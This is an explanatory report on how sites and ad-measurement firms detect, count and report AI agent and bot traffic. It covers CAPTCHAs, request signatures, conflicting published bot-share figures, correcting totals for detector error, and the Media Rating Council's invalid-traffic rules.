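A CAPTCHA tests an ability, so it gets weaker as agents gain that ability. Designers can make the puzzles harder, but people have to solve them too, including those with poor eyesight or little time. Proof-of-work is also weak evidence that a visitor is human, because the calculation doesn't require a person.

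Signatures, attestation tokens and credentials depend on secret keys, so an agent that gets better at shopping or reading pages doesn't get better at forging another operator's signature. More capable models might help an attacker steal a key or find a flaw in the software that stores it, and a weakness in the underlying mathematics would affect everyone who used it. Barring these failures, a valid signature will be as good evidence in five years as it is now.

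But however strong the proof, Web Bot Auth covers only operators that want sites to recognise them. Meunier and Major say that an agent that doesn't want to identify itself should choose another protocol. Participation could even fall as agents improve, because an operator whose agent easily passes for an ordinary customer gains little from signing if some sites block every agent that declares itself. Sites can encourage signing by offering signed agents benefits such as fewer challenges or higher request limits.

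Cequence recommends saving extra checks for important actions, such as payments and account changes, Pogorelec reports. Of the 281,627 agent visits it sampled in mid-October, 85 per cent involved only reading pages or comparing products. A bank that asks for a fingerprint or security key before a transfer can confirm that its customer approved the payment, even if the customer's AI assistant filled in the form.

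When a woman's AI assistant opens a news article on her own laptop, the request has no signature and the device is genuine. If she has a personhood credential, it's valid, and a good enough agent can solve a CAPTCHA. These checks would give the site the same results if she had opened the article herself.

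## Estimating and reporting agent traffic at scale

Any total for agent traffic is an estimate because some agents pass every available check. Published estimates vary widely, partly because detectors make errors and partly because companies count different things.

### What the published volumes count

On 3 June 2026 Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, announced that bots had overtaken people online. IBM's *The web’s top user?* puts the bots' share at 57.6 per cent of requests. Hello Partner's *Bots have now surpassed human traffic online, says Cloudflare CEO* (2026) puts it at 57.2 per cent and says that these are requests for HTML, the code of the web page. Across requests of every kind, bots accounted for only 34.8 per cent of Cloudflare's traffic that month, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026).

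Both figures can be right, because a person's browser requests a page and then its images, fonts and scripts, while a simple crawler may fetch only the page. The figures would be consistent if people's browsers made about two and a half times as many requests per page as bots did.

Neither figure counts visitors. Sandi Besen of IBM Research points out that a single question to a research agent can set off about 20 searches. Her colleague Rynne Whitnah says that Google's AMP feature, which stores copies of pages and serves them to readers, probably lowers the human count.

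The date when bots overtook people is also uncertain. Cloudflare's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) divided requests for HTML among people, AI bots and other bots. Search Engine Journal reports that people made 47 per cent of these requests on 2 December 2025, so by that count bots were ahead six months before Prince's announcement. According to Osmonbekov's *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (2026), the French security company Thales dates the change to 2023. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* reports that Thales found 53 per cent of traffic was automated in 2025. However, Thales measures traffic to the sites and services it defends, where bots tend to concentrate.

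Cloudflare's split between bots and people also depends on its cutoff score. According to Cloudflare's *Bot classes*, the company scores requests and counts 1 to 29 as bots and 30 or more as people. It has no undecided class, so an agent that scores 30 or more adds to the human total.

A change in how requests are scored can look like a change in traffic. On 24 September 2026, bots' measured share of all requests jumped by about two percentage points, with increases that day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker thinks Cloudflare probably changed what it classes as automated, since bots in unrelated countries were unlikely to become busier at once.

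### How much of the traffic comes from agents

Most bots aren't AI agents. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) draws on more than a quadrillion interactions with its customers' sites and services in 2025. It divides AI-driven traffic into crawlers that gather training data, scrapers that fetch fresh information for AI products, and agents. Agents made up 1.7 per cent of AI-driven traffic in December 2025. Their traffic had grown nearly 80-fold in a year, but from a very low base.

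It is easy to forget what that percentage is a share of. In MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026), Solomon of HUMAN says that "about 2%" of the online traffic the company observed came from agents. If he meant the figure in the report, it was a share of AI-driven traffic only.

Combining sources gives a rough estimate of agents' share of all traffic. In June 2026 bots made about 35 per cent of requests on Cloudflare's network, and AI-related bots made about a third of those, or 12 per cent of the total. If 1.7 per cent of these AI requests came from agents, then agents made about 0.2 per cent of all requests. The calculation combines data from two companies' customers at dates six months apart, so it gives only an order of magnitude.

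HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) reports that AI browsers produced nearly three-quarters of agent traffic in April 2026. This figure leaves out agents that HUMAN didn't recognise. The company identifies operators partly by their User-Agent text, which it acknowledges is unreliable. AI browsers often run on their users' own computers, where they are hardest to identify, so their true share could be considerably higher.

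A web-wide average is a poor guide to any particular site. In HUMAN's data, 77 per cent of agents' activity was on product and search pages and 3.6 per cent was on content pages. A shop may therefore receive many more agents than a news site with the same number of visitors.

### Why published invalid-traffic rates disagree

Rates of invalid traffic in advertising vary even more. The first four figures below come from PPC Land and the last from Fraudlogix, which sells fraud detection.

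| Firm | Rate | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| DoubleVerify | 0.6% | Fraud and SIVT on protected campaigns in North America |
| Integral Ad Science (IAS) | 1.2% | Invalid traffic worldwide before the 2026 World Cup |
| Lunio | 3.1% | Retailers' search campaigns without Google's AI Max feature |
| Lunio | 17.6% | Traffic from LinkedIn ads |
| Fraudlogix | 20.6% | 105.7 billion ad impressions worldwide |

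DoubleVerify's figure covers fraud and sophisticated invalid traffic (SIVT), so it leaves out declared crawlers, which are general invalid traffic (GIVT). Lunio measures clicks, while Fraudlogix measures impressions. Suppose bots load 2 per cent of a campaign's ads but click ten times as often as people. They then make about 17 per cent of the clicks, so a firm measuring impressions could correctly report 2 per cent while a firm measuring clicks reports 17 per cent.

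Filtering out bots before an ad loads also lowers the invalid rate that firms measure afterwards. If 100,000 of a million opportunities to show an ad come from bots, the invalid rate is 10 per cent. If a filter then blocks 90 per cent of the bots and none of the people, 910,000 ads load, 10,000 of them for bots, and the rate falls to 1.1 per cent. DoubleVerify's customers pay for this kind of protection, so their campaigns aren't a fair sample of the web.

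Better detection can increase invalid-traffic figures even if the traffic itself hasn't changed. PPC Land reports that changes to Google's ad-buying tool Display & Video 360 in July 2025 were expected to roughly double some of the tool's figures.

All these firms have a commercial interest in the rates they report. A low rate on protected campaigns suggests that the protection works, and a high rate elsewhere suggests that advertisers need it. Fraudlogix says its 20.6 per cent rate represents about $37 billion of US advertising spending at risk.

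A low published rate also limits how many people the detector can wrongly flag. If a firm flags 0.6 per cent of impressions, false alarms can't exceed that share of impressions. But the rate may be low because the firm flags only the most obvious cases, which would mean missing more agents.

### Correcting a total for known errors

In a hypothetical example, a site receives 1,000,000 visits, 1 per cent of them from undeclared agents. Its detector has a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a false positive rate of 3.16 per cent. The second figure is the rate at which the FP-Inconsistent rules wrongly flagged students' requests.

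| | Visits | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| People | 990,000 | 31,284 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 40,784 |

Only 23 per cent of flagged visits come from agents. A site that counted every flagged visit as an agent visit would report that agents make up 4.1 per cent of its traffic, four times the true figure.

If the site knows its detector's error rates, it can correct the total. Let *p* be the true share of agents, *s* the sensitivity, *f* the false positive rate and *q* the share of visits flagged. The flagged visits are the agents caught plus the people wrongly flagged, so

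*q* = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

Rearranging this gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

In the example, *p* = (0.040784 − 0.0316) / (0.95 − 0.0316) = 0.01, or 1 per cent, which is correct. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The correction improves the total but doesn't show which of the flagged visits came from people. It also depends heavily on the false positive rate. If that rate is actually 4 per cent and the site still uses 3.16, the estimate rises to 1.9 per cent. If it is actually 2 per cent, the estimate falls to about minus 0.25 per cent, which is impossible.

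The 3.16 per cent rate came from only 2,206 requests. If the requests were independent, a standard 95 per cent range for the rate would be about 2.4 to 3.9 per cent, which the formula converts to a share of agents between 0.2 and 1.8 per cent. The real uncertainty is greater, because the requests probably weren't independent and all came from students.

To estimate agents' share of its traffic to within 0.2 percentage points, the site would need about 35,000 visits that it knows came from people, all independent and typical of its audience. Counting more traffic wouldn't help much, because the site can already measure the flagged share to within about 0.04 points from a million visits.

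Other detectors may raise more false alarms. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study that found "soft block" rates of 7 to 15 per cent on real traffic. At 7 per cent, the detector in the example would wrongly flag 69,300 people, and only 12 per cent of its flags would be right.

### When detection falls and traffic doesn't

Suppose the detector's sensitivity falls from 95 to 40 per cent and nobody notices. The site still receives 10,000 visits from agents, but the detector now flags only 4,000 of them, along with the same 31,284 people. The flagged share drops to 3.53 per cent. Using the old sensitivity, the site calculates

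*p* = (0.035284 − 0.0316) / (0.95 − 0.0316) ≈ 0.004.

The reported share of visits made by agents falls from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent, even though the number of agents hasn't changed. With the correct sensitivity of 40 per cent, the formula would still have given 1 per cent.

A detector's sensitivity could easily fall without any fault in its code. Suppose it recognised 95 per cent of agents' visits, and then 58 per cent of those visits moved to a new product that it never recognised. Its overall sensitivity would fall to about 40 per cent. A test on the old agents would still show 95 per cent, so the site has to test new agents as they appear and weight the results by how much people use each one.

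Published trends can also reflect changes in detection. PPC Land reports that the rate of fraud and sophisticated invalid traffic (SIVT) measured by DoubleVerify in North America fell by 41 per cent in a year. Fraud may have fallen, but the measured rate would also fall if more fraud went undetected.

Small differences are also hard to interpret. The rate IAS measured fell from 1.203 per cent before the 2026 World Cup to 1.134 per cent after it began, but IAS had expected a larger seasonal decline, to 0.876 per cent. There may have been more bots than IAS forecast, but a rise of about a quarter of a percentage point in the false positive rate, perhaps because fans used unfamiliar devices, would produce much the same result.

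If a detector's errors stay constant, its estimates can show the trend in agent traffic more reliably than the level. A false positive rate that is always half a percentage point too high shifts every month's estimate by about the same amount. But both agents and browsers change, and a Safari or Firefox update can suddenly alter the false positive rate.

### The evidence that auditors require

The Media Rating Council (MRC) requires accredited firms to have evidence for each rule they use to detect invalid traffic, and to keep that evidence for at least a year after they change or retire the rule. They must also keep samples of legitimate traffic to study their false positives and false negatives.

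At least once a year, each firm must assess the risks to its detection and check whether its methods still work, looking separately at websites, apps and internet-connected televisions. A firm that uses machine learning must test its model on data that wasn't used to train it. It must also give customers error estimates for cases where it expects the model to do worse, such as when data is missing. The MRC expects firms to use findings from human reviewers to update their models at least several times a year.

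These rules would require a firm to investigate a fall in sensitivity like the one in the example, but they don't guarantee that the firm would notice the fall in time. A new agent could become popular between two updates. The firm's analysis of false negatives might also miss it, because known agents are much easier to test than unknown ones.

The MRC generally treats errors as material, meaning large enough to matter, if they reach 5 per cent of reported activity, individually or combined. In the example, false alarms amount to 3.1 per cent of all visits. Even if the detector also missed every agent, which would add 1 per cent, the total of 4.1 per cent would be below the threshold.

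The MRC still requires firms to have controls that detect and correct smaller errors. It also allows a lower threshold for very large campaigns. But the duty to tell buyers and sellers about errors applies mainly to material ones, so a firm that missed every agent in the example might never have to tell them.

A threshold based on all traffic is a poor test of how well a firm detects something rare, and it can hide who bears the cost of mistakes. If each visit produces one impression and advertisers pay $10 per thousand impressions, the original detector saves advertisers $95 by catching 9,500 agents but costs publishers $313 by excluding people.

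### Visits that a firm can't classify

Sometimes a measurement firm doesn't receive enough information to judge a visit. The Media Rating Council requires firms to report a decision rate, the share of impressions for which they had enough evidence to decide. In the council's example, a firm measures 100 impressions and has full information on 80 and usable partial information on another 5, so its decision rate is 85 per cent. The firm reports the other 15 as unknown.

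The unknown share can matter more than the invalid rate. Suppose a firm classifies 850,000 of a million impressions and finds that 8,500 of those, or 1 per cent, are invalid. If none of the unknown impressions is invalid, the overall rate is 0.85 per cent. If all of them are, it is 15.85 per cent. The true rate is probably much nearer the lower figure, but the firm's data doesn't show that.

Browser privacy features increase the number of unknown visits. The MRC addressed this in an April 2024 update to its rules, set out in *2024 IVT Interim Updates* (Ivie, Oliveri and Pinelli, 2024). Under the update, firms must comply with privacy rules and not try to circumvent them. At least once a year, they must review how much their detection relies on IP addresses, User-Agent text and tracking individual users, and whether they have lost access to any of these.

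Firms also have to break down their decision rates by source and reason, and show how much traffic is unknown because of privacy restrictions. A firm that detects sophisticated invalid traffic (SIVT) should try to distinguish real privacy protection from attempts to avoid detection. It should count a visit as invalid if it can show that the visitor was evading detection, and leave it as unknown if the browser merely withholds information.

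The distinction is sensible but hard to apply. A bot can copy the settings of a privacy-conscious Firefox user, and the two may then look identical to the firm. If they do, the firm has to either exclude the person's traffic or count the bot's as valid.

A firm with a high decision rate can still make wrong decisions. A local agent uses its owner's real browser, so the firm often receives everything it normally needs to judge a visit. It may then decide that the visit is valid instead of counting it as unknown. The MRC requires evidence that a firm's signals are sufficient, but that evidence would be hard to produce for an agent whose signals match its owner's.

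Requiring visitors to log in doesn't reliably separate agents from people. The MRC lets firms use account checks as evidence that visits are valid, but only if they repeat the checks and keep analysing what the accounts do. An AI assistant shopping through its owner's account could still pass these checks, because the account belongs to a real person.

The MRC also forbids firms from labeling filtered traffic "human". It explains that some invalid traffic will go undetected, that SIVT detection doesn't verify that a person is present, and that people can produce invalid traffic too. The approved labels are "gross" for the unfiltered count, "net" after GIVT filtering, and "total net" after both GIVT and SIVT filtering.

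### Checking only a sample

A firm can save computing power by checking only some impressions. The Media Rating Council (MRC) permits this but prefers a decision on every impression. The firm must show that its sampling method works as well as checking everything and is just as hard for fraudsters to reverse-engineer. The MRC discourages simple schemes such as checking every hundredth impression, because a fraudster might discover the pattern.

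Reports based on a sample must include a standard error, which measures how much a result would vary by chance from sample to sample. If a firm checks 10,000 impressions at random and flags 4 per cent, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points. This covers only chance variation, not mistakes in flagging. If three-quarters of the flags are wrong, as in the earlier example, about three-quarters would still be wrong in a sample of ten million.

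### Filtering, secrecy and later corrections

Firms can filter invalid traffic before an ad loads or remove it from the count afterwards. Filtering first saves the advertiser money, but it also lets a fraudster send two versions of a bot, see which one receives ads, and learn which details exposed the other.

The Media Rating Council therefore doesn't require firms to filter traffic beforehand, but it always requires them to analyse it afterwards. A firm that filters beforehand must disclose this and estimate the effect on its figures. Otherwise a buyer could mistake the 1.1 per cent in the earlier example for the share of bots that tried to load ads. A firm can also identify a bot in advance, let the ad load and remove the impression later, so that the fraudster doesn't learn the bot was detected.

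Worry about reverse engineering also limits what firms publish about their detectors, and they don't have to describe their methods in detail. The MRC tells them to share decision rates only with customers they have vetted, since a low rate could show fraudsters where detection is weak. Specialist detection firms must tell customers about the technical limits of their service and their past experience with false positives. Firms keep their detailed error analysis internal, but auditors can inspect it.

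Because of this secrecy, outsiders can't easily check whether a detector works on current agents. Publishing a list of the agents it misses would help people trying to evade it. Its average sensitivity across several unnamed agents would reveal much less and still let buyers see whether detection was getting worse.

When a firm discovers a new kind of invalid traffic, it must recheck any earlier data it still has. The MRC requires it to go back at least 14 days from the date it finished developing the new filter, and to consider going back further for long campaigns. If the earlier figures were materially wrong, the firm must tell the buyers and sellers who used them.

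A new agent may have been visiting sites for three months before a firm can recognise it. If the firm then corrects only the last two weeks of its traffic counts, the agent's traffic will appear to start suddenly, ten or eleven weeks late. Readers of an agent traffic chart therefore need to know when the firm changed its detector.

Publishers can challenge a firm's figures. If the parties can't settle a disagreement, it may go to the MRC, whose involvement is voluntary and non-binding. Publishers should act quickly, because the firm may keep the addresses of the pages where the ads appeared available for only seven days unless a contract says otherwise.

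### What accreditation did and didn't promise

After Adalytics published a report in March 2025, advertisers wondered how bots could receive ads when accredited firms were checking the traffic. The Media Rating Council responded in *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) that accreditation covers less than some readers had assumed.

DoubleVerify, HUMAN and IAS were all accredited to detect invalid traffic after an ad loads. DoubleVerify and HUMAN were also accredited to detect bots before an ad is sold, but they only supply lists or verdicts to the companies that run ad sales. Those companies decide whether to use them, so a bot could receive an ad even if DoubleVerify or HUMAN had correctly identified it.

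Some of the products that Adalytics examined weren't accredited, including the IAS tool for publishers that, according to Adalytics, had classified some declared bots as people. If Adalytics is right, that tool had a serious fault, but this isn't evidence that the audited service failed.

The test for the audited services is whether they removed the bots' impressions from the final count, which an outsider can't tell from seeing an ad load. The MRC said it hadn't tested each of Adalytics's examples. It believed the firms probably had the relevant records and encouraged them to share them with their clients. Its audits don't cover billing, so they can't establish whether any particular advertiser paid for a bot.

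The MRC's defence is strongest for declared bots. One of the bots in the report, HTTP Archive, has been on the industry's list since 2013. Independent accountants check every year that accredited firms apply the list to live traffic, and they inspect code and test the firms' controls. This gives reasonable assurance that declared bots are filtered, though it doesn't prove that every impression from them was removed.

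The MRC promises much less for harder cases such as URLScan, another bot in the report, which isn't on the list. It said it couldn't be certain that firms had caught all such traffic, and that it was "very likely a material amount of SIVT goes undetected". The MRC may have been using "material" loosely, but in its own standard the word generally means at least 5 per cent of reported activity.

Both sides had an interest in the dispute. The MRC was defending its audits, and it described Adalytics as a competitor of many of the firms that Adalytics writes about. It also credited Adalytics's reports with encouraging more rigour and transparency. Adalytics had warned that it was hard to tell who was responsible for showing an ad to a bot.

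Accreditation is therefore good evidence that a firm applies the shared lists and has working controls. But it doesn't come with a published figure for the share of AI agents the firm detects, and buyers shouldn't assume that an accredited firm can recognise an AI assistant in someone's everyday browser.

### Reporting agents with a range

A firm could make its figures more useful by testing its detector every month on current agents, including local ones. With 200 test visits, a fall in sensitivity from 95 to 40 per cent would be obvious, because the detector would catch about 80 visits instead of 190. The firm would also need a large group of people whose visits it could identify, including users of privacy tools and screen readers, to keep its estimate of the false positive rate up to date.

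It could then report declared agents, unknown visits and suspected agents separately. The following invented report covers a million visits and uses the error rates from the first example.

| Category | Visits |
|---|---|
| Declared agents, confirmed by address or signature | 20,000 |
| Unknown, because of missing information | 50,000 |
| Other visits that the detector flagged | 37,929 |
| Other visits that the detector passed | 892,071 |
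| **Total** | **1,000,000** |

The last two categories contain 930,000 visits. Applying the correction to them gives an estimate of 9,300 undeclared agents. The range is roughly 2,000 to 17,000, allowing for uncertainty in the false positive rate. The firm should publish the range with the estimate, along with the date of its last test and any recent change to the detector. The range would still be too narrow if the firm had not tested a popular new agent.

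Counting declared agents separately matters more now that ad buyers can compare sites. Since the 2024 update, firms that detect SIVT have had to report the invalid share and decision rate for each site with enough traffic. Ivie and colleagues explain that this helps advertisers avoid sites with a lot of invalid traffic. Without a separate line for declared agents, a site that many people's assistants visit could look much like one that buys bot traffic. Salon's former revenue chief made a similar complaint.

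The estimate of undeclared agents can help an advertiser judge an audience, but the advertiser can't use it directly to adjust a bill, because nobody knows which 9,300 impressions came from those agents. Deducting all 37,929 flagged visits would mean refusing to pay for about 29,000 visits by people.
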